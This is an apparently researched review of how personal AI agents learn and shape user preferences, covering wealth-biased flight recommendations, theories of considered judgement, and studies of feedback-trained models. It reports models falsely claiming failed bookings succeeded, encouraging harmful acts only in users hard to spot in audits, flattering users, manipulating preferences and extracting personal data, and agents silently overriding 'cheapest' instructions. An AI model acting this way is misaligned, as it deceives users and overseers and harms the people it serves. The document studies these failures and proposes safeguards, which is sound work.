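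Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that some models may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest flight that would suit someone with the user's income. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed the price against anything else, or that a cheaper flight existed. If the user then books the more expensive flight, the agent may record the booking as a preference for expensive flights.

The conflict can also work against poorer users. When users asked for the most comfortable flight, the agents recommended more expensive flights to everyone, but still recommended cheaper flights to poor users than to wealthy ones. Poor users therefore probably got less comfortable flights than wealthy users who made the same request.

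A numerical limit worked much better than a word. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap almost disappeared for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the cheapest flight was $91 and the average prices for the two groups cannot differ by more than $109 if the agent obeys the limit. A price cap therefore limits the gap, but a smaller gap does not show that the agent has stopped considering the user's wealth.

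Blocking the agent's access to the user's financial details had the clearest effect, reducing the gap for flights to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. Blocking other details left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When the models could not see the user's job, the monthly insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5 and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8, but fell from $124 to $105 for GPT-5-mini. Priyanshu and colleagues think the gap widened because the models gave more weight to the financial details they could still see.

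The agents could also learn about wealth from emails. When they could read the user's ten emails but not the profile, the gap for flights was $59 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they could open only two emails, the gaps were $248 and $175. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always opened the two financial emails first, so under this limit it rarely saw anything else about the user.

Priyanshu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that hiding sensitive details is not enough because agents can reconstruct them from other information. When the financial details were blocked, the gap nearly vanished, even though the agents could still see the user's job and neighbourhood. The emails were also fairly explicit, and one about a tax return mentioned capital gains of $847,000. In practice, blocking a field in a profile will probably achieve little if the agent can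 read the same facts in the user's inbox.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge. The users were invented and either clearly rich or clearly poor, which may exaggerate the effect. Each trial was a single request, so the user could not reply that the flights were too expensive. The researchers did not test an instruction to ignore the user's finances. They measured prices but not satisfaction, so they cannot say whether the more expensive recommendations made anyone worse off, except where a recommendation went against the user's request.

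An agent can avoid most of these conflicts by using what it infers about a user only to settle what the instruction leaves open. If the user asks for a flight, the agent can put a more comfortable one first, as long as it explains why and also shows the cheapest. If the user asks for the cheapest flight, the agent should find it, whatever it infers from their income. It can say that it thinks they would be happier in a better seat, but the user decides. This instruction is also easy to check, because a few lines of ordinary code can sort the flights by price before the user sees them.

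## Studies of reflection and considered judgement

A request for the cheapest flight is easy to follow because the user is unlikely to reject it later. The tracking request is harder because the user asked for privacy, clicked "accept", and then wished they had refused after reading where the data went. Many people would say the later wish should count most because the user formed it with more information and time.

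### Why a considered judgement might come first

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that people have wants about their own wants. An addict may crave a drug but want not to act on the craving. When this addict takes the drug, Frankfurt argues, the force that moves them is not their own. Another addict may have the same craving but never have considered whether they want it. Their behaviour looks the same because both take the drug.

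A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Course notes from Pomona College discuss the example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand patients, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore cares most about *second-order volitions*, which are wants about which of one's desires should lead to action.

A user who clicks "accept" on a tracking request and is annoyed at their own impatience resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. An agent that learns from the click will serve a desire the user would like to resist. If the user has never thought about tracking, Frankfurt's argument gives the agent no reason to discount the click.

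The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned a similar idea into a test for policy. In *Nudge* (2008), they wrote that people who design choices should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) illustrates the test with invented people. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking, and is glad when graphic warnings on the packet make him quit. Both would approve of these measures beforehand as well as afterwards.

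Mary's case is less clear. She prefers whichever health plan she starts in, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with better cover, and she stays in it. Sunstein accepts that Mary's approval is not enough to choose between the two plans, although it would rule out a plan she disliked. Choosing between them would require finding out which plan is better for her, or which one well-informed people pick when they have no default.

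### Is there a settled preference underneath?

Economists who want to correct people's mistakes often try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this question may have no answer.

They imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds all published information. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts do not determine how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If reasoning does not settle this, he can take whichever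 is at the front, as Joe does, without making a mistake.

In that case, removing Joe's errors would not uncover a fixed preference. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who expect to find one are picturing an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent would reason. The slow, deliberate part of the mind is a poor candidate for this agent, because it evolved later than the automatic part and may not work without it. This is a problem for Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement, which treats the preferences of the deliberate "system 2" as what the user really wants.

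A user might know every company that would receive their browsing record and still have no fixed view of how much privacy they would give up to read an article. If they accept or refuse depending on which is easier, the agent has no grounds for calling either answer a mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than necessary for identical energy are making a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. A user who closes a cookie banner to refuse cookies, when closing it doesn't refuse them, has also made a clear mistake. The objection applies instead to trade-offs between different kinds of value, which include most decisions about privacy.

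### Reflection has frames too

Even a considered judgement can depend on how the person was briefed. Sunstein describes Thomas, who must decide whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, and Thomas agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against the operation and stresses what he could lose by having it, and Thomas follows that advice too.

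Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that this contentment would last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website with the opposite emphasis and wish he had chosen differently. Similarly, the user who regretted accepting tracking after reading about advertising companies might have been content if they had instead read about how advertising pays for journalism.

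The time of day when people choose can also affect decisions made well in advance. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. An agent that asks its user a week ahead avoids the temptation of an immediate reward, but how the user feels when asked can still affect the answer.

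The order in which a person thinks about a problem can also determine the result. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences broke his own rules for rational choice.

To resolve the conflict, Savage imagined both choices as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered. For those 11, both choices were between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain sum and changed his second answer to match. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think it was the only correct solution. Someone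 who trusted their second answer more could have changed the first instead.

### Replies to the objection

Sunstein thinks cases like Luke's and Ted's, where people know what they want, are very common. In an online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, large or small, in any part of life, and opened with "Many people believe", which invites agreement.

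Sugden prefers to count how many people use self-restraint tools. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users gave gamblers a button to lock their own accounts, and they locked about 3,000 a week. That is at most 6% of users in a year. But Laibson's model suggests that low use does not show that people are content.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that correcting a preference requires an inner rational agent. If someone cares about their health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge, those attitudes are enough to conclude that they would rather not binge. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this reply by defining a person's corrected preferences, without reference to an inner agent, as those they would have if their attitudes were consistent.

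However, people can usually make their attitudes consistent in more than one way. Savage could have changed either answer. A user who asked for privacy and then accepted tracking could withdraw the request or decide that accepting was a mistake. Their regret is further evidence that the click didn't reflect what they wanted, but one particular article prompted it.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, which they call *regularisation*. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can build a consistent set of preferences from them to choose a treatment, without claiming that the patient had those preferences all along. An agent could likewise treat its model of the user as a working guess that the user can correct.

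The best defence of reflective endorsement is probably that a user who learns the facts, thinks them over and gives an answer has made a real judgement, whether or not a perfectly rational self would agree. The agent has good reason to follow that judgement, but should not assume it is the only one the user could have reached.

### Teaching an agent through conversation

Interviewers can draw out considered judgements by showing people where their answers conflict and asking them to think again. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, gave a similar task to a language model. They recruited 21 people from the University of Waterloo to teach it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. Participants watched a simulated agent collect apples on a small grid, where each of four agents owned an orchard. The conversation had four stages:

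1. The system showed a few varied examples, and the participant explained why each was or was not respectful.
2. The language model guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others. The participant responded, and could go back to the examples if their view had changed.
3. The system asked about the example it was least sure of. If the model gave an example a 55% chance of being respectful and a 45% chance of being disrespectful, its uncertainty was 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. At 95% and 5%, it was only 0.10.
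4. The model read the whole conversation and used it to judge new examples.

The model and the conversation together served as that participant's reward function. Nine other people used the system to teach an autonomous car what to do in moral dilemmas, such as whether to swerve and hit one group of people instead of another. Afterwards, everyone in both studies labelled 50 examples, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the system and the competing methods.

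| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the reflective conversation | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points in the first study, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 13. It added 12 in the second, but with only nine people the interval ran from 4 to 27.

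Participants disagreed a good deal about respect. They used 12 different features between them, and only one pair of people used the same set. This explains why a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. They agreed more about the car, and the pooled labels worked well there.

Blair and colleagues point out that their method needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. But it did not save people time. The conversation about respect took 16 minutes on average, while labelling 30 examples would have taken about eight at the participants' usual speed. For the car, about seven minutes of labelling produced a more accurate model than 18 minutes of conversation. The system used GPT-3.5, so a current model might learn much more from the same conversation.

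The gain from reflection is also hard to interpret because participants labelled the examples after the conversation. Several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and seven of the 21 had changed their view enough to go back through the examples. The system may have scored better partly because participants had adopted its categories. Researchers could test this by giving different people different suggestions and comparing their labels, or by having some people label the examples without any conversation.

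### Whether second thoughts favour words or choices

None of the privacy experiments described so far gave people all three of new facts, time to think and a free chance to reverse a real choice. Several provided one or two of these, with mixed results.

People acted more in line with their stated concern for privacy when they learned about a specific harm, as in the message-writing experiment and the simulated shop. But seeing a table that compared digital wallets moved MIT students towards the usual choice and away from what many of them had said about companies.

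Reflection can also lead people to correct what they have said. Many did so when Colnago and colleagues questioned them about their dismissive answers. Some people who reviewed their answers to consent pop-ups did not know what their ideal settings were, so their reflection supported neither their stated nor their revealed preferences.

Reflection therefore does not consistently favour stated or revealed preferences. Which it favours seems to depend on what people learn, although these studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Users will probably express more regret to an agent that explains only the risks of tracking than to one that also explains what they get in return. An agent should therefore record what it told the user along with the user's answer.

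Regret also depends on luck. Two people can take the same risk with their data for the same reward, and it may be that only the one whose data leaks regrets it, although the other's decision was no better. Many people never find out what happened to their data. An agent that takes a lack of complaints as approval will count these people as satisfied.

### Judging an agent from the user's later point of view

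An agent that works for someone for years also has to deal with changes in what they want, some of which it may have caused. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule for this, though they have not tested it. They treat a person's preferences as something that changes over time along with the person's beliefs and circumstances. A course of events is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

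Here τ (tau) is everything that happened, θ_T (theta) is the person's preferences at the end, and D is how dissatisfied the person would be looking back. Dissatisfaction is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The number ε (epsilon) is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

The rule is appealing because it would count against an agent that accepted tracking whenever its user was in a hurry, if the user later regretted it. It would also allow an agent to block an article the user wanted at the time, if the user was later glad.

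But an agent can pass this test by changing the person. Suppose the user's dissatisfaction D runs from 0 to 10 and ε is 2. One agent leaves its user's views alone and accepts a few requests it should have refused, so the user ends the year with a dissatisfaction of 3. Another agent spends the year persuading its user that privacy is pointless and accepts every request, and its user ends with a dissatisfaction of 0. The test rejects the first agent and allows the second.

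Frankfurt's account has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on strict versions of such accounts, it does not matter where a person's wants about their wants came from. Other philosophers object that someone whose education left them unable to question their attitudes is governed by whoever taught them. Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with a motive, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards it, but a thoroughly persuaded user would feel neither.

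Kanwal and Tran do not rely on later endorsement alone. They add four other limits:

- **Bounded influence.** The agent may move the person's preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The agent must not be expected to make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- **Inner coherence.** The agent must not cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
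- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the agent is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The last two would do little to stop the persuasive agent. A user who has come to think privacy is pointless may feel no inner conflict, and the agent can be quite sure what they want. Epistemic integrity would rule out lies, but an agent can still change someone's mind with a one-sided selection of true facts. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the bound on influence.

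Under that bound, the agent calculates at every moment the distance between the person's expected preferences with the agent and their expected preferences under the baseline. No single distance may exceed one limit, and the sum of the distances may not exceed another.

Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each distance as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline. If a user's tolerance of tracking would stay at 2 out of 10 under the baseline, and the limit is 1, the agent could therefore raise it to 3 in a day. If the agent calculates the distance daily, a lasting change of one point would use up a total limit of 30 in 30 days, even if the user had good reasons for the change.

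The formula also compares averages. If an agent's methods were equally likely to push the user down to 0 or up to 4, the average would still be 2, and the formula would show no influence. Designers could fix this by comparing the full range of likely outcomes instead.

The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system might use a human tutor as its baseline. They also accept that minimal intervention is a poor standard where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave designers to set the baseline and all the limits, so designers still have to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

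Designers could also require the user's approval in advance. Luke and Ted would have approved of their reminders and warnings, while the user whose agent talked them out of caring about privacy would probably have refused. But another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, likes talking on the phone while driving and is glad of vivid warnings only after they change his mind. Requiring him to want that result in advance would have kept the warnings from him. The agent could instead ask users to approve its methods, since someone who enjoys phoning while driving may still agree to hear accurate facts about crashes.

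## Tests and records of systems that influence what they learn from

Users can approve an agent's methods only if somebody knows what those methods are. Developers who train an agent to raise a score may not know its methods, because training strengthens whatever raised the score, including behaviour that nobody planned. If the score comes from the user's clicks or ratings, the agent can raise it by serving the user better, by changing how it presents a choice, or by changing the user.

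The user in the earlier example reads one tracking request in five, accepts 30% of those, and leaves the rest at the default. Suppose the agent now sets the default, and its developers count every accepted request as a success because they assume people accept what they want.

| What the agent does | Accepted requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Turns tracking off by default | 6 |
| Turns tracking on by default | 86 |
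| Turns tracking on and makes requests so long that the user reads only one in ten | 93 |
| Turns tracking on and persuades the user to accept 60% of the requests they read | 92 |

In the first three rows, the user's wishes stay the same. In the last row they change, but only because the agent changed them. The developers would see a rising score in every case.

The loop can start without any such reward. An agent that only tries to set the default its user seems to prefer will keep whichever default it starts with, because this user mostly leaves the default alone. So two identical users can end up with opposite settings.

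*Manipulation* is changing what a person chooses or wants through methods they would reject if they understood them. Making a request so long that nobody reads it would qualify. Giving a user accurate facts about tracking probably would not, even if the facts changed the user's mind, so the size of a change cannot show whether it was manipulation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" for a gradual version in which a system's own objectives become part of what the user wants.

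### Which version of the user to serve

If a system can change what its user wants, its designers have to decide whether to count the user's wishes at the start, at each moment, or at the end. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function, R_θ, depends on their state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Anything the system does can change θ.

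In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from three conspiracy theories, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that maximises Bob's final opinion of what happened will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob approves of all of it.

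Serving Bob's initial wishes protects him from conversion. But if he is already a believer when the system starts serving him, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Serving initial wishes can also give a person a life they hate. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he is miserable.

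| What the system serves | Influence it can reward | Legitimate change or help it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Keeping people as they were, or pushing them into a life they come to dislike | Later changes of mind |
| Current preferences at each moment | Making people easier to satisfy | Change that would make people harder to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Anything the person ends up approving | Change that would lead to a worse final rating |
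| Preferences the person would have had without the system | Anything those preferences favour | Improvements that need the system's help |
| Current preferences, with no effect on how they develop | None | Teaching, therapy and most other help that changes people |
| Current preferences, one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait | Help that takes several steps |
| One set that designers consider correct | Anything that set favours, even if it leads the person away from it | Departures from the designers' choice |
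| Only actions that no possible version of the person rates worse than inaction | Influence that every version accepts | Almost everything, if the versions disagree |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommendation systems that learn from engagement resemble the second row. Standard RLHF resembles the third, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. Having the system plan over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem. It removes influence that takes a long time to benefit the system, but it also makes the system overlook long-term harms, such as the trust a site loses through clickbait.

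The numbers for Bob do not determine which answer is right, because they could equally describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and then loves music. Most people would be glad that somebody had influenced that child. Adding one Bob's −100 to another Bob's +100 also assumes that both measure satisfaction on the same scale.

The last row is the safest of the eight, but its safety depends on what happens when the system does nothing. If a personal agent ignores a website's tracking request, the default applies, and the website's owner chose that default for their own reasons. An agent that improved on the default might still give the user a result far from what they wanted.

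### Models trained on simulated approval

Carroll and colleagues worked out what an ideal optimiser would do, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to do the same. The researchers used models that are now old and small, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

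In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated encouragement highly, so the model learned to encourage them.

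The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them. A developer who read conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the 2%, and so of missing the behaviour.

Two safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the first model learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to flag.

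Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that training can find such a weakness but doesn't measure how many people have it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. The paper acknowledges that people may sincerely want to hand over some decisions, but training on these ratings would give a system an incentive to encourage them to do so.

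### Hearts, goodbyes and a withdrawn update

Meta has trained a model on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicted whether a reply would receive a heart. About one in a thousand replies received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight in the first, a little in the second and more in the third. Each version answered at least a million user messages.

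| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes answering a greeting with a farewell. But the new goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If the new goodbyes got hearts at the same rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%.

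Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also noticed. Users may have liked that tone, or they may have reacted to it the way people return a smile. The hearts don't show which, and the increase was only 28 hearts per 100,000 replies.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta project, which aimed directly at engagement. The project produced 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The exception was version 12, for which one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%, even though its reward model had rated the new replies above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. The developers concluded that they had trained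 too hard on the reward model's imperfect predictions, and afterwards tried to keep the share of comparisons won by new replies below 65%.

This limit protects the company's measure of success, but it would not detect a model that raised engagement in ways users regretted. Nie and colleagues report many measures of quality, but they don't report whether people who talked to the characters for longer were glad they had. In the two-self model, longer use can mean either more benefit or less.

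They did decide against training directly on thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to skip them when the model asked a clarifying question. Han and colleagues saw something similar. Their heart-trained models ended replies with a question about half as often. Many of the missing questions were probably polite offers of more help, but a personal agent trained this way could also stop asking what its user wants.

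According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this addition and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

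OpenAI's published account of the failure includes no separate test of each change, so the ratings may have been only one of several causes. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something about the update was slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the model had just been trained to earn them, so a good result was weak evidence that users were better off. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a model because of concerns about its behaviour, even when such trials look good.

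### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting which ones each user would reply to, share, or linger on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users that February for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the personalised timeline and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the posts, with the two timelines mixed together in random order.

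The personalised posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and the political ones among them 0.75 more. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users felt somewhat worse about those opponents after reading them.

When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one, users rated the personalised posts 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, a very small difference, but rated the personalised political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the personalised timeline, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the lower ratings for political posts.

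Ranking by what users said they wanted also introduced a bias. When the researchers picked each user's ten favourites from the roughly 20 posts, anger and hostility fell, mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With so few posts to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether users would have welcomed polite posts from their opponents.

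The audit is good evidence that the ranking changed what people saw and how they felt immediately afterwards, but it does not show that the ranking changed what they wanted in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The algorithm also influenced the comparison timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

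### Chatbots that draw people out

A conversation gives a system more ways to influence someone than a ranked list does. Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of them instructed to extract personal data. The instructed chatbots obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The most effective strategies used the social side of conversation and kept people's sense of risk low.

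IESE Insight's *The contexts putting your privacy at risk* describes a chatbot called Amanda that told people what made her furious, asked what made them furious, and sympathised with their answers. People trusted this version more than one that simply went on to the next question. The experiment measured trust, not how much people disclosed, but Luci, the shopping assistant in Berlin, seemed to engage people long before language models could hold a conversation.

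The same article also reports that mentally tired people were more likely to disclose information despite their stated concerns, especially when they were in a good mood, and that people disclosed more after relaxing breathing exercises. In another experiment, everyone could skip survey questions, but people disclosed less when the listed answers included "I prefer not to provide this information."

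Each time a user discloses something to an agent that learns from them, the agent gains a fact for the user's profile and evidence that the user does not mind sharing such facts. An agent with a warm manner could therefore conclude that a user who was only being sociable cares little about privacy, and then ask for more personal information.

The profile itself may increase the agent's influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people ranked three similar pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI's recommended ranking in advance, regardless of the person's views. For half the participants, the AI fitted its arguments to their values and circumstances. In that group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their rankings moved further towards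 the AI's recommendation.

Participants who heard arguments tailored to them felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as noticeably more correct, trustworthy or likeable. Satisfaction ratings would therefore have given little sign of the influence. Adapting only the AI's conversational style had no reliable effect on people's choices. Results on other topics are mixed, and Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages tailored to the reader worked no better than general ones. People may also be unusually easy to sway when choosing between stocks that are about equally good, but many privacy decisions also involve nearly equal options.

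### How easily a system can move each signal

The studies measured influence in different units, so the following order, from easiest to hardest to move, is a judgement.

| Signal | How a system can move it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | Changing the default, the order, or what it shows | People spent more time on Twitter's personalised timeline without wanting more of its political posts |
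| Hearts and thumbs-up | A cheerful tone, flattery, a friendly ending | Hearts rose by 28% while the helpfulness score fell |
| Personal disclosures | Sympathy and talk about itself | Chatbots designed to extract data obtained more of it |
| Choices made after advice | Arguments fitted to the user | 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% |
| Considered judgements | A one-sided briefing, or a sense of shared authorship | People endorsed an agent's views that differed from their own |
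| Instructions given before the agent acts | Influencing the next instruction, or reading the current one loosely | Some agents recommended expensive flights to wealthy users who had asked for the cheapest |

Clicks are the easiest signal for a system to influence because it can change them without changing anyone's mind. An instruction is the hardest because it already exists when the agent starts work. It may still be inaccurate, since the user may not have had the current case in mind when writing it.

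Considered judgements are a less reliable guide to what people want than they seem. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports that people who had helped to design an agent to represent their preferences accepted its views as their own, even where the agent's views and theirs were clearly expressed differently. Some of these differences may have been only in wording. But people who have spent time shaping an agent may check its conclusions less carefully, in which case their approval would reflect their trust in the agent more than what they want.

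### Safeguards

The simplest protection against the loop in the running case is to learn from choices whose frame the agent did not pick. The agent can randomise its default, just as it can randomise the order of options. Suppose it normally sets tracking on by default, but sets it off for a random 100 of 1,000 requests. Goldin and Reck's method should then recover the user's 30% acceptance rate with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the user refuses more often than they accept.

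Experimenting in the other direction does more harm. If the agent normally turned tracking off by default and switched it on by default for 100 requests, it would allow tracking on 80 that the user never read. The user would probably have refused about 56 of those, and the agent could not get the data back. For such decisions, it would be better for the agent to ask the user directly a few times, with no default. Neither method detects persuasion, because if the agent has talked a user out of caring about privacy, the user will give the same answer under every default.

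Another proposal is to have one system ask users what they want and keep it separate from the system that has a stake in the answers. In the Twitter audit, the researchers who asked users about posts had no stake in how long those users stayed on Twitter. In OpenAI's trial, by contrast, the ratings that helped train the model also helped judge it. For a personal agent, a separate program could ask the user once a month about a few past decisions, with the agent choosing neither the questions nor the decisions.

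The monthly review must also stay separate from the next round of training. If developers reward the agent for good answers in the review, the agent again gains by influencing those answers, and it has a month to do so. They can avoid this by using the review only to decide whether to release or withdraw a version. Even then, developers who discard version after version until one passes will slowly select for agents that are good at passing. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the second model was separate from the one it checked, but training still produced behaviour that it missed.

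Limits on influence would address persuasion directly, but they require a measure of how far the agent has moved its user. The bound proposed by Kanwal and Tran compares the user with an imagined version of the user who never had the agent, which nobody can observe. Comparing choices before and after a conversation, as Rahman and colleagues did, is more practical. Before advising on an important decision, an agent could ask what the user is inclined to do, then compare that with what the user chooses. If the user nearly always ends up agreeing with the agent, the advice may be excellent or the influence too strong, and someone should read the conversations to find out which.

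Designers can also restrict how an agent influences its user, which is closer to what makes manipulation objectionable. They could forbid the agent from arguing for wider access to the user's data, or from tailoring its arguments to the user's moods and worries. A rule like this would sometimes block good advice, but a developer could check whether the agent followed it by reading what the agent wrote, without guessing what the user would have wanted without the agent's influence.

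The remaining safeguard is a record of inferred preferences that the user can read and correct. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends storing preferences in this form because the agent's evidence about them is noisy and people's preferences are often unstable. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) tested an agent that keeps an explicit memory for each user, asks when a request is ambiguous, and updates the memory after feedback. It adapted faster to changed preferences than agents that lacked the memory or received only answers to their questions or only later feedback. But faster adaptation does not help if the agent caused the change, because the agent will record the new preference as the user's own.

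Users may also approve a record that is wrong, as the people who helped design their agents seem to have done. An entry such as "You allow tracking on news sites" is easy to approve without checking. A more useful entry would be "You allowed tracking on 86 of 100 news sites. I had already turned tracking on for all 100. You opened 20 of the requests and refused 14 of those."
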